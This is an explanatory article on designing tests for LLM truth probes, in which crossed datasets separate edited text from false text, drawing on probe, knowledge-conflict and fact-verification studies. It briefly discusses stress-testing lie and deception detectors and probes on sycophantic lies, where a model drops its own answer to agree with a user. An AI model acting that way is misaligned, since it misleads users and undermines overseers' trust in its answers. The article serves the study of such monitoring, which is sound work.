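# Crossed designs that separate edited text from false text in tests of truth probes

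## Truth probes and substituted passages

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes for each piece of a text, to predict whether the text is true. Researchers build these probes because a model's answers don't reliably show what it learned in training. A model can output a false statement in one conversation and correct the same statement in another, and a working probe would flag the statement as false in both.

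Testing a truth probe requires texts that the tester already knows to be true or false. An easy way to make a false text is to take a true passage and replace the answer to some question with another name, date or number. The result, called a substituted passage, is false, but it has also been edited and usually contradicts what the model learned. A probe that separates substituted passages from their originals could therefore be responding to any of these three properties. A crossed design is a dataset that contains every combination of the properties under study, including edited passages that are still true and unedited passages that are false. This lets an experimenter estimate the effect of each property separately.

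### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and processes them in a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector per token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each vector contains 4,096 numbers. A twenty-token sentence therefore yields 640 vectors, and anyone building a probe must choose which to read.

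Most truth probes use activations from the end of the statement. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, give the usual reason, which is that each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so only the last position has access to the whole sentence. An experiment by Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, supports the choice. They asked a model to label the sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true or false. They then replaced Chicago with Toronto, which makes the sentence true, and copied activations from this second run into the first, one position and layer at a time. The answer moved toward "true" when they copied activations at the city's name, at the end of the statement with its period, or at the very end of the prompt. Marks and Tegmark took the activations at the end of the statement to represent its truth,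 and put their probes there. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that nothing guarantees the signal survives to the last token, and their probe examines every token.

Once the builder has picked a vector h, a linear probe computes

score = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and shifts the total by a constant b to get a score. A score above zero counts as "true". The probe thus separates the activations of true and false statements with a flat boundary. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) defines the "truth direction" as the direction at right angles to that boundary, which is w.

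Logistic regression is one of several ways to find w. It starts from labeled examples and adjusts the weights until the score, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, matches the labels as closely as possible. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that the squeezed score is not a calibrated probability, so a value of 0.5 might come from an uncertain model or a weak probe.

The difference-of-means probe needs no fitting procedure. The builder averages the activations of the true statements and those of the false statements, then subtracts the false average from the true one to get w. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and true statements averaged (3, 1) while false ones averaged (1, 2). Then w = (2, −1). Setting b = −2.5 puts the boundary halfway between the averages. A new statement with activation (2.5, 1) scores 5 − 1 − 2.5 = 1.5, which puts it on the true side.

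Marks and Tegmark prefer the difference-of-means method because logistic regression can miss the truth direction. If the model represents a second feature along a direction that is not at right angles to truth, logistic regression tilts w to avoid interference from that feature, and the tilted w may still classify well. This matters whenever truth occurs together with something else. They tested the probes by adding each one's direction to the activations of false statements and measuring how far the model's answers moved toward "true", with 0 for no effect and 1 for full conversion. In a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with city statements and their negations as training data, the difference-of-means direction scored 0.85 and the logistic regression direction 0.33. The gap was smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model (0.81 against 0.61). The two kinds of probe were about equally accurate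 as classifiers throughout, so accuracy alone would not have shown the difference.

### Training, testing and AUROC

Poulis and colleagues follow a typical procedure. They start from 1,594 statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France", half of them false. They record the activation at the last token of each statement, train a probe on 1,116 of the statements, and score it on the remaining 478. A harder test, the transfer test, scores the probe on a different kind of statement from the kind it was trained on.

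The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) established for radiologists that this area is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. For a truth probe, it is the probability that a random true statement scores above a random false one. In another example with invented numbers, three true statements score 2.1, 0.8 and 0.3, and two false ones score 0.5 and −1.0. The probe orders five of the six true-false pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

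An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. A value near 0 means that the probe ranks nearly every pair the wrong way round, which takes as much information as ranking them correctly. The constant b has no effect on AUROC because it shifts all scores by the same amount. This makes AUROC convenient for comparing probes, but it slightly overstates how well they work in use, where someone must pick a threshold. *Social Priors* (2026) reports one test in which the median AUROC was 0.96, yet at a threshold that misclassified 1% of the negatives, the probe caught only half of the positives.

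### Where truth directions stand

There is good evidence that a single direction can separate simple true statements from simple false ones. *Social Priors* tested one direction, fitted once on the open model Qwen3-32B and then frozen. On 200 new statements, it reached an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00 in each of 15 models. Such probes also detect more than telltale words. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on the wording of Marks and Tegmark's statements, with no access to a model, and they performed close to chance on most of the datasets. In one transfer test, from statements about cities to negated statements about Spanish vocabulary, the wording classifier had an accuracy of 0.50, while the published probes had reached 0.96 and 0.99.

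Truth directions depend on the layer and the task, which limits how general they are. In Poulis and colleagues' experiments, a probe trained on city statements was nearly perfect from layer 4 onward. On negated versions of such statements, its AUROC was about 0 between layers 4 and 10 because it classified true negations as false and false ones as true. This error disappeared in the middle layers, which is also where *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that probe accuracy peaks. Directions for arithmetic emerged in later layers than directions for recalled facts. A probe trained on statements that count over two cities scored 0.57 on statements that count over five, while a probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82. Even putting a question such as "Is the following correct?" before the statement changed the direction.

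How well a probe transfers also depends on the kind of truth. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, and found that each transferred well to the others. The same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where a model drops its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the domains at once did well everywhere, so a general direction exists, but training on one domain does not reliably find it.

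In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published truth, lie and deception probes on cases where truth is opposed to a property that usually accompanies it. In one test, the correct answer to a sum breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer follows it. A probe trained on statements like Marks and Tegmark's, adapted to chat, fell to an AUROC of 0.105 because it mostly ranked answers by whether they followed the instruction. Every one of the published probes failed at least one test. Truth probes may also track coherence or likelihood, which *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) could not rule out for its own probes. Another possibility is that they track whether a statement is commonly believed, which Marks and Tegmark conceded that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot distinguish from whether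 it is true.

### Stored knowledge and passages that contradict it

A model can get an answer from the text in front of it or from stored knowledge, which is what it learned in training and can state without a document. Papers call stored knowledge "parametric knowledge" because it is in the model's parameters.

To find out what a model has stored, researchers ask it the question "closed-book", without any passage, and compare its answer with the passage. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) did this for several question-answering datasets and found many conflicts without introducing any. In Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with Wikipedia passages, the model's answer conflicted with the passage in 54% of examples for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 39% for the larger Mixtral-8x7B. A single closed-book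 answer may be a lucky guess, though, and *Task Matters* (2025) counts a fact as stored only if the model gives the same answer under every variation of the prompt. Checking a sentence against an atlas shows whether it is true, but not what the model has stored. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example of a sentence that places the city of Bissau in Congo. The sentence is false, but a model that never saw the name in training has stored nothing about it that a probe could recover.

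Researchers first wrote passages that contradict stored knowledge to learn whether question-answering systems use the documents they are given. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) take a question and a passage containing its answer, and replace the answer everywhere in the passage with another entity. In their leading example, the question is whom the United States fought in World War I. The original passage reads "The United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917", and the substituted passage has Taiwan in place of Germany. A system that uses the passage should now answer "Taiwan", but the one in the example still answered "Germany". The tests used only questions that the system had answered correctly from the original passage. On these, a model trained on Natural Questions still gave the original answer up to 20%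 of the time, and one trained on news articles up to 75%.

People who work on eliciting what a model knows want such passages for the opposite reason. Here "Germany" is the answer they hope to recover, and "Taiwan" is the one that the text makes plausible. In the original passage the two answers are the same, so a method that repeats the text scores as well as one that retrieves stored knowledge. Only passages where the plausible answer differs from the true one can distinguish the two methods. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test sets are too easy because they contain nothing more salient to the model than truth. They tried elicitation methods on political statements with unrelated labels for accuracy and political leaning. Most methods sorted the statements by leaning,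 even when the prompt was about accuracy.

### The two-by-two table

In a passage of several sentences, the claim is the one proposition whose truth the probe is meant to detect. In the example, the claim is that the United States declared war on a certain country on a certain day. A passage is edited if someone changed its text after it was written, and true if its claim fits the facts. These two factors can vary independently, but the way people usually build datasets links them.

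Each combination of factor values is a cell. The sentences in the upper right and lower left cells are invented illustrations.

| | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Diagonal: "The United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917." | Off-diagonal: "The United States declared war on Germany in May 1915, days after the sinking of the Lusitania." |
| Edited | Off-diagonal: "The United States declared war on the German Empire on April 6, 1917." | Diagonal: "The United States declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917." |

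Ordinary substitution datasets contain only the diagonal cells, which hold unedited true text and edited false text. The off-diagonal cells hold edited text that is still true and false text that nobody edited. The German Empire sentence remains true because the edit swaps in another name for the same country, one of several kinds of substitution that Longpre and colleagues define. The Lusitania sentence represents a writer's own mistake. Its error is in the date because few writers would get the enemy wrong, which suggests that natural falsehoods may differ in kind from manufactured ones.

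In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) uses the term "perfect aliasing" for two labels that agree on every example a probe learns from, which makes training toward one the same computation as training toward the other. Jayabahu's labels are a secret bit and the answer that a game prescribes, but the same reasoning applies to "edited" and "false" in a dataset with only the diagonal cells, where those two labels are identical. In the off-diagonal cells the labels are opposites, so a probe that ranks those passages perfectly by truth has an AUROC for truth of 1, and one that ranks them perfectly by the absence of editing has an AUROC of 0.

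The table leaves out the third factor, disagreement, which is present when a passage's claim contradicts the answer the model gives without the passage. A probe that seems to detect truth could plausibly be detecting disagreement instead. *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe on LLaMA-3-8B can recognize such conflicts with about 80% accuracy. The Taiwan sentence almost certainly contradicts the answer any current model would give. For the Lusitania sentence, disagreement depends on whether the model has the date right.

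## What accuracy on originals and substitutes leaves undecided

Even perfect accuracy on a substitution dataset can't show which property a probe detects. Let F stand for a false claim, E for editing and D for disagreement, each 1 if the property is present and 0 if not. In the cleanest kind of substitution dataset, the experimenter keeps only questions that the model answers correctly from stored knowledge. Every original then has F = E = D = 0, and every substitute has F = E = D = 1.

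Three probes could have the scores s = F, s = E and s = D. On these passages, all three would output 0 for each original and 1 for each substitute. With substitutes as the positive class, each probe would have an AUROC of 1, and so would any weighted blend of the three. AUROC, accuracy and every other measure of performance depend only on the scores and labels. These are the same for all three probes, so no analysis of them can distinguish the probes. Statisticians would call the probe's target unidentified.

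The problem also affects training. In a substitution dataset the three labels always agree, so the probe will use whatever is easiest to read from the activations. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) reports a synthetic test in which standard probes did not respond to an irrelevant feature when it was unrelated to the training label, but responded to it strongly when the two agreed 90% of the time.

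### More data of the same kind

A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of how well a probe separates originals from substitutes, but it doesn't show which property the probe uses. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.90 on 100 originals and 100 substitutes, the standard error is about 0.02. With 10,000 of each, it would be about 0.002.

Holding out whole questions for the test set prevents a probe from scoring well by memorizing details of a question's passages during training. But the test passages still come from the same two cells, so a probe that tracks editing can score as well as one that tracks truth.

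Testing on another dataset has the same weakness if its false passages were made in the same way. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Why So Gullible?*, trained a small classifier inside a question-answering system to recognize passages in which they had replaced the answer with a random name of the same type. They trained it on Natural Questions and tested it on TriviaQA, where it still improved the system's answers. They took this as a sign that the classifier did not rely on shortcuts. However, they had altered the TriviaQA passages by the same procedure, so a classifier that only detected swapped names would have transferred too.

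Hong and colleagues note that a random replacement is occasionally another name for the same person, as when "Mark Twain" replaces "Samuel Clemens", so the edited passage is still true. Such passages could help to distinguish edited text from false text, but only if someone finds them, relabels them and scores them separately. Otherwise they just add a few wrong labels.

### The traces of a substitution

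This matters mainly because substitution is crude and can leave several kinds of trace that a language model could detect.

The replacement is often an improbable word for its position. After "The United States declared war on", a language model presumably gives "Germany" a much higher probability than "Taiwan". Human graders working for Longpre and colleagues judged the answer a grammatical fit in 98% of original passages, but in only 84% of those with a random replacement of the same type. On questions from its training set, the question-answering model was more confident with the original passage than with the substitute in 74% of cases.

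The new name may also clash with the text around it. Hong and colleagues found such a mismatch in 27.5% of the name-swapped passages they checked. In their example, Patrick Denham replaces Roy Raymond as the founder of Victoria's Secret, but the founder's wife is still called Gaye Raymond. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sentence that makes London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument. Avoiding these clashes requires keeping track of many details. For a person, *MemoReason* (2026) lists names, age, gendered forms, nationality and relationships among the attributes that may have to stay consistent across a document.

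Substitution can leave some mentions of the old answer in place. Xie and colleagues replaced only exact matches when they tested name swapping. A program that searches for "Roy Raymond" would miss a later "Raymond" or "Mr. Raymond", leaving two conflicting answers in the passage.

Length also changes. A name swap adds or removes only a few words, but the effect is larger when a language model rewrites the passage. When Hong and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite passages, the results were about 16% longer on average than name-swapped passages, partly because GPT-4 sometimes added sentences to justify the new answer.

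A random draw can also replace a famous name with an obscure one, or the reverse. In one of Longpre and colleagues' examples, the candidates to replace Saint Peter at the gates of heaven include Mary Quant and Bon Jovi. Their model was more likely to accept more popular replacements, at least on questions close to its training data. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) ran this kind of test on 31 models and found that frequency usually matters, but found no such effect in some sizes of Qwen3.

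Models respond to some of these traces. Xie and colleagues contradicted the same stored answers in two ways, by swapping names and by having ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting a different answer. Models tended to keep their own answer after reading the swapped text but give it up after reading the fluent passage. With two fluent passages and no other evidence, ChatGPT kept its own answer on fewer than 4% of the questions in PopQA, a set of questions about entities in Wikidata. Both kinds of passage disagree with stored knowledge, so disagreement can't explain the difference. Xie and colleagues attribute it to the incoherence of the swapped text, and *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) likewise attributes the contrast between Xie and colleagues' results and earlier ones to the quality of the evidence.

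Even an edit that contradicts nothing can disrupt a model's output. When Longpre and colleagues replaced an answer with an alias, their model gave neither name at least 15% of the time. That figure overstates the disruption, because in 40% of the cases they examined, the output was a variant of the original answer that strict string matching had counted as wrong.

### Reading the traces from activations

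A change in a model's answers does not prove that a linear probe can find the trace in its activations. Recent work on detecting machine-written text comes closer to showing that a probe can. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran human and machine texts through Llama-3-8B and recorded the activations at the last token. The two groups overlapped in the first layer, but by layer 6 a flat boundary separated them. The researchers then trained a linear probe on each layer and averaged the scores, which gave an AUROC between 0.90 and 1.00 on 16 test sets covering different subjects, languages, text generators and writing tasks. Between 10 and 100 training texts were enough to approach full performance.

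The same probes respond to partial editing. When Quaremba and colleagues applied them to human texts that an AI had polished to different degrees, the score moved further toward the machine side the more the AI had changed, even though the probes were trained only on the labels "human" and "machine". Vishnyakov and Gaintseva (2026), in *SV-Detect*, got similar results from GPT-Neo-2.7B, a much older model, by averaging the activations over all tokens. Their detector had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on one benchmark and also worked on text that a machine had polished or rewritten. Its signal partly followed recognizable features of vocabulary and style, but the surface features they had chosen by hand left much of it unexplained.

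Both studies show that a language model's activations contain information about how a text was produced, though neither study is about truth. This finding is most relevant to datasets in which a language model wrote the false passages. There is less evidence for datasets in which a program swapped a single name, since that edit leaves no machine style in the text.

The closest example is the classifier that Hong and colleagues trained. When a quarter of the passages contained a swapped name, it flagged 65% of the altered passages, and 96% of the passages it flagged were altered. It did about as well on machine-rewritten passages after training on passages of that kind. GPT-3.5 did little better than guessing when asked directly which passages had been rewritten. 18% of its picks were right when 15% of the passages were altered, and 38% were right when 35% were altered.

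That result, like any other on such data, doesn't show whether the classifier detected falsehood or alteration, because every altered passage was also false. One hint that it detected alteration is that Hong and colleagues had to train it on both swapped names and machine rewriting for it to handle both. A detector of falsehood should depend little on which method produced the false passage.

### A probe for knowledge conflicts

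The problem affects published conclusions. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) investigated whether a language model's activations show that a passage contradicts the model's stored knowledge. They got the model's stored answer to each question, then presented the question with a passage that either supported or contradicted that answer. At every layer, they trained a logistic regression on the activations at the last token of the prompt to tell the two kinds of passage apart.

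In Llama-3-8B, probe accuracy was at chance in the early layers, began to rise around layer 8 and peaked at about 90% near layer 14. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the model detects the conflict internally. In *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) trained probes on the same two classes in Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B and interpreted the results the same way. They then developed a method for steering a model toward the passage or toward its own memory.

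When training their probes, Zhao and colleagues penalized large weights, repeated the training with 20 random seeds, and tested on questions that were not in the training data. These standard precautions do not control for differences between the two classes, which depend on how the passages in each dataset were produced.

| Dataset | Passage that supports the stored answer | Passage that contradicts it |
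|---|---|---|
| NQSwap, by Longpre and colleagues | Original passage | The same passage with a random name of the same type in place of the answer |
| Macnoise, by Hong and colleagues | Original passage | A language model's rewriting of the passage, which no longer supports the answer |
| ConflictQA, by Xie and colleagues | A language model's account of why its own answer is right | Evidence that ChatGPT made up for a different answer |

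The 90% figure comes from NQSwap, where the probe could be responding to disagreement with stored knowledge, to falsehood, or to any trace of the swap. Macnoise removes some of the clumsiness of name swapping, but it adds a difference between human and machine writing. A "conflict probe" for Macnoise could therefore be telling human from machine writing, as Quaremba and colleagues' detector does.

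ConflictQA is the most helpful of the three because language models wrote both passages, which weakens the explanation that a probe is detecting machine-written style. The contradicting passage is also sometimes true, because Xie and colleagues kept questions that the model gets wrong. In one of their examples, the model's stored answer is that Martin Ransohoff produced the film *The Cardinal*, and the contradicting passage correctly names Otto Preminger. A probe that separates the two kinds of passage well is therefore unlikely to be simply detecting falsehood.

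Disagreement is still not the only possible explanation. One passage was written from what a model recalls, while the other was written to support an answer chosen in advance. For instance, ChatGPT appealed to an official government website when arguing that Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France. A probe might detect this kind of special pleading, or only that the model assigns the invented text a lower probability.

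Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern across layers in all three datasets, as one would expect if a single conflict signal produced all the results. But different traces could also reach the last token at about the same depth, and the probes might not share a direction. Training a probe on NQSwap and testing it on ConflictQA would have been more informative, but they report results only for probes trained and tested on the same dataset.

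Chance accuracy in the early layers seems to count against a superficial explanation. Zhao and colleagues interpret it to mean that those layers contain no information about the conflict. It does rule out some mistakes, such as one class being much larger than the other or the prompts in the two classes ending differently, because either could let a probe beat 50% from the first layer onward.

Near-chance accuracy in the early layers doesn't rule out a response to editing. The probe reads the last token of the prompt, which comes after the passage and is probably much the same in every example. By these layers, the model has moved little information from the passage to that position, so a probe there should be near chance for almost any property of the passage. Reading the activations at the swapped name would be a better test.

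Some traces also take several layers to compute. A model can detect the clash between London and the Washington Monument only by retrieving the fact of where the monument stands, so a signal of incoherence could arise in the same middle layers as a signal of falsehood. In Quaremba and colleagues' experiments, machine and human texts also overlapped in the first layer and separated in later ones, even without such a clash.

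A further experiment by Zhao and colleagues avoids part of the problem. They used only passages that contradict the model's memory, and trained probes to predict whether the model would answer from the passage or from memory. Accuracy peaked around layer 16, slightly later than for probes that detect conflict. Every NQSwap passage in this comparison contains a swap, so the presence of an edit can't distinguish the two groups. The quality of the edit still might, because models are less likely to follow clumsy substitutions than fluent ones.

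### The text-only floor

An easy precaution is to train a wording classifier like the ones that *How High Is 0.6?* applied to Marks and Tegmark's statements. The paper calls such a classifier's score the floor. The experimenter fits a simple text classifier to the probe's training texts and labels, then scores the classifier and the probe on the same test set.

The classifier normally works from word counts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes the standard method, TF-IDF, which turns each text into a list of numbers, one per word in the vocabulary. Each number reflects how often the word occurs in that text, and TF-IDF gives more weight to words that occur in fewer texts. A logistic regression then learns one weight per word. *How High Is 0.6?* also counts word pairs and short strings of characters. It chooses among several kinds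 of classifier using part of the training data, and uses the test set only once.

The probe's result can then be expressed as a share of the room above the floor:

share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the best possible score, 1 for the truth datasets. In one transfer test, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on comparisons of numbers, and the probes then classified Spanish-English translations with an accuracy of 0.97. The floor was 0.49. The probes therefore covered (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 0.94, of the distance from floor to ceiling, so wording explains almost none of their success.

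Within a single dataset, most floors are near chance, but some are far higher. *How High Is 0.6?* reports an accuracy of 0.62 for a set of common claims, 0.65 for the translations, and 0.99 and 0.97 for the two sets of number comparisons. In a list of statements that one number is larger than another, those that begin with a high number are usually true. A classifier can learn this pattern without comparing the two numbers, so high accuracy on such statements is not evidence that a probe has found truth.

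Some transfer floors are far below chance. A text classifier trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements scored 0.00 accuracy. It had learned which numbers go with true statements, and in the new dataset the same numbers go with false ones. The floor for transfer from city statements to their negations is 0.35 for a similar reason. Each negated statement repeats a pair of names from the training data with "not" added and the label reversed, so a classifier that memorized the label for each pair gets the negated statement wrong.

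The formula above makes no sense for such floors, and *How High Is 0.6?* compares the raw scores instead. On the "smaller than" statements, the published probe for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an accuracy of 0.07, close to what the wording cue alone would produce. The probe for the 70-billion-parameter model reached 0.55. On the negated city statements, the smaller model's probe did better, with 0.75 against 0.37 for the larger model's.

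Other probing studies have also found high floors. *How High Is 0.6?* also re-examined probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations. The probes' accuracies were between 0.94 and 0.98, and the floors were between 0.92 and 0.98. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that word counts alone detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.97, only 0.01 to 0.08 below its activation probes. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a popular fake-news dataset, raises the general concern that a high score is no evidence of sophisticated inference if a very simple text model already does almost perfectly.

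*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe's score as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a text classifier and always guessing the most common label. A score that fails to beat both leaves open whether the model has the information.

Zhao and colleagues report no text-only floor. It would probably be low for NQSwap, because the replacements come from the answers to other questions in the same dataset. A name that is wrong in one passage may be right in another, so word counts are little help in telling wrong names from right ones. The floor for Macnoise could well be higher, since the rewriting changes style and length.

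A low floor on NQSwap would therefore be only mildly reassuring. It would exclude traces that a word-counting classifier can learn from a limited set of passages. That classifier has no background knowledge about Washington, so it can't detect that London doesn't belong beside the monument. It also can't estimate how improbable a name is in its sentence, which language models learn to do in training. *How High Is 0.6?* defines the room above the floor to include everything the model adds through its training or its own computation. For a substituted passage, that includes detecting that the text has been altered as well as detecting that the claim is false.

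A stronger text classifier would not show whether a probe detects falsehood or signs of editing. A second language model, used in place of word counts, would detect improbable names and clashes with the context. But it could also score well by detecting false claims, such as that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. A classifier good enough to catch every trace of editing would catch the false claims as well, so its score could not serve as the baseline a truth probe has to beat. The experimenter has to change the passages to separate editing from falsehood.

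## Edited passages that stay true

Researchers can use edited passages with true claims to distinguish a probe that detects falsehood from one that detects editing, but only if the true edits leave the same traces as the false ones. If the true edits are smoother, a probe that responds to clumsy editing will also give them high truth scores and look like a truth probe. Most of the effort in producing passages for this cell therefore goes into making the true edits as noticeable as the false ones.

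### Five kinds of true edit

The table shows one example of each method. The sentences about the war are invented, but the figures for the Toyota Prius come from a real revision of a Wikipedia article.

| Method | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Alias for the answer | "The United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917." | "The United States declared war on the German Empire on April 6, 1917." |
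| Another correct answer | "In 1917, the United States declared war on Germany." | "In 1917, the United States declared war on Austria-Hungary." |
| Rewrite by a language model | "The United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917." | "On April 6, 1917, Congress voted to go to war with Germany." |
| Correction of an error | "The United States declared war on Germany in May 1915, days after the sinking of the Lusitania." | "The United States declared war on Germany in April 1917, almost two years after the sinking of the Lusitania." |
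| Genuine revision | Prius sales of 4.7 million | Prius sales of 5.264 million |

An alias is the easiest replacement to find, because Wikidata, a public database of facts, lists alternative names for its entries. But because an alias refers to the same thing as the original name, it reproduces the unusual wording of a substitution without the clash between a new entity and the rest of the passage.

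Substituting a second correct answer does bring in a new entity, but it can make the passage false. Austria-Hungary is a correct answer to the question of whom the United States fought in World War I, but the United States didn't declare war on it until December 7, 1917. Putting "Austria-Hungary" into the sentence dated April 6 would make that sentence false. The label therefore has to reflect whether the passage's claim is true, even when the substituted answer is correct for the question. Questions with several correct answers seem fairly common. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 outputs that matched neither the original answer nor a random substitute, and found that five were other correct answers.

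Rewriting a passage with a language model changes much more text than swapping a name, so it suits datasets whose false passages also come from a language model. Correcting an error turns a false passage into a true one, the reverse of the usual edit, and can serve as one half of a mirrored design, but it requires a supply of naturally false passages. Genuine revisions take no effort to write, but the experimenter can't control what the editor changed.

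### Aliases and other substitutions

Longpre and colleagues built most of the tools for editing by substitution. Their program finds questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organization or place, and looks up the answer in Wikidata. It can replace the answer in four ways. Human graders judged whether each replacement was grammatical in its sentence. They also highlighted the words that answered the question, which shows whether a reader would find the new answer.

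| Replacement | Example in place of "Saint Peter" | Grammatical | Reader finds the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original passage) | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |
| Alias from Wikidata | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
| Same type, from the answers in the dataset | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Same type, from Wikidata, within a chosen range of popularity | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
| Different type, from the answers in the dataset | the United Nations | 16% | not rated |

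Each row is based on only 80 to 100 passages, so the two-point gap between aliases and same-type swaps is well within chance. The two disturb the grammar about equally, which makes them a reasonable pair for a crossed design. Swaps across types would be a poor choice for the false cell because almost no true edit is that disruptive. Longpre and colleagues made these swaps awkward on purpose, to test robustness to nonsense.

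The popularity method produced text as grammatical as the originals, possibly because Longpre and colleagues used it in their experiments only for people. A person's name fits almost any sentence about a person, while a date or a place more often needs a different preposition or article. The experimenter sets the range of popularity, measured in monthly Wikipedia page views, so the replacement is about as popular as the original answer only if that range is close to the original answer's value.

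Aliases also disturb a model's answers, though less than strict answer matching suggested. If the 40 failures that Longpre and colleagues examined are typical, counting variants of the original name as correct would reduce the lowest failure rate from 15% to about 9%. Among the remaining failures, the model answered with an unrelated word from the passage 11 times and with a name found nowhere in it six times. An alias swap can change how a model processes a passage even though the swap contradicts nothing, so a small drop in a probe's score after such a swap does not show that the probe mainly tracks editing.

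### The same author for true and false text

When a language model writes the false passages, the true ones should come from the same model. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, ran an early test with machine-written text among both the true and the false examples. They took news articles with questions about them and removed the sentence most likely to contain each answer. They then put the question at the end of the article and had Grover, a language model trained on news, answer it in one sentence. Human annotators discarded the 29% of answers that made no sense and labeled the rest true or false.

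The detector was a version of Grover with a linear classifier on the activations at the last token. This is close to a truth probe, except that training also adjusted the language model. It distinguished false machine answers from true ones with 71% accuracy, compared with 51% for always guessing the more common label. When Schuster and colleagues used human answers as the true class instead, accuracy rose to 83%. From this second test alone, one could not tell how much of the 83% came from Grover's style.

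Even the 71% partly reflects answer length rather than truth. An answer counted as false if any part of it was false, so false answers tended to be longer. A classifier given only the length was 56% accurate. When the researchers restricted the test to false answers of at most ten words, the detector's accuracy fell to 62%.

Their other experiment shows how an automatic edit meant to make a sentence false can fail to do so. They deleted "not" or "no" from some places in news articles and inserted it in an equal number of others. The detector was 53% accurate with two changes per article and 65% accurate with ten. Human readers also missed many of the altered articles. When the researchers examined those, they found that the inserted negation had changed the meaning in only 60% of them. The edits that left the meaning unchanged belong among the harmless edits.

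Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, found the effect of authorship in larger news collections, where humans had written all of the real news and ChatGPT had written about half of the fake news. On a collection of celebrity news, ten detectors caught about 98% or more of the machine-written fakes but only 56% to 78% of the human-written ones. Su and colleagues then had ChatGPT paraphrase real articles, which changed the wording but kept the content true. The detectors were much worse at recognizing these paraphrases as real than the human-written originals, which showed that they were partly using machine authorship as a sign of falsehood. Adding paraphrased real news to the training data reduced the bias.

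The method of Xie and colleagues can supply both the true and the false cell when passages need to support a chosen answer. ChatGPT wrote both the false passage about Néma and the true one about Otto Preminger. A second model then checked whether each passage supported its answer, and the researchers discarded those that did not. In a manual check of 200 examples, the second model was right 99% of the time. But it checked only whether the passage supported the answer, so a passage with a true answer could still contain invented details, and the experimenter must check the other sentences separately.

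### Genuine revisions from Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editing history contains many passages that someone changed to keep them true. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) used this history to build VitaminC, a dataset for testing fact-checking systems. A classifier searched about 200 million revisions for the sentences most likely to contain a factual change. Human annotators examined 304,671 of these and judged that 107,056 (35%) did contain one. Many of the other edits only reworded the sentence, for example by replacing "stringent" with "drastic", and could serve as placebo edits.

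For each factual revision, annotators wrote short claims that one version of the sentence supports and the other refutes. The older Prius sentence supports the claim that Prius sold fewer than 5 million units, and the revised one supports the claim that it sold more. These claims are useful for a probe experiment because they identify exactly which proposition changed.

However, VitaminC's labels record whether a sentence supports a claim, not whether the sentence is true. In the Prius example, the older version counts sales through September 2014, while the revised version gives a higher total through July 2014. Cumulative sales cannot fall, so at least one version contains an error. An experimenter needs to check a revised sentence against a reliable source for the relevant date before placing it in the true cell.

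The experimenter must also remove the dataset's artificial revisions, which make up a third of it. To cover facts that rarely change, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay had annotators alter other Wikipedia sentences, for example to make them support a false claim. These altered sentences belong with the edited false passages.

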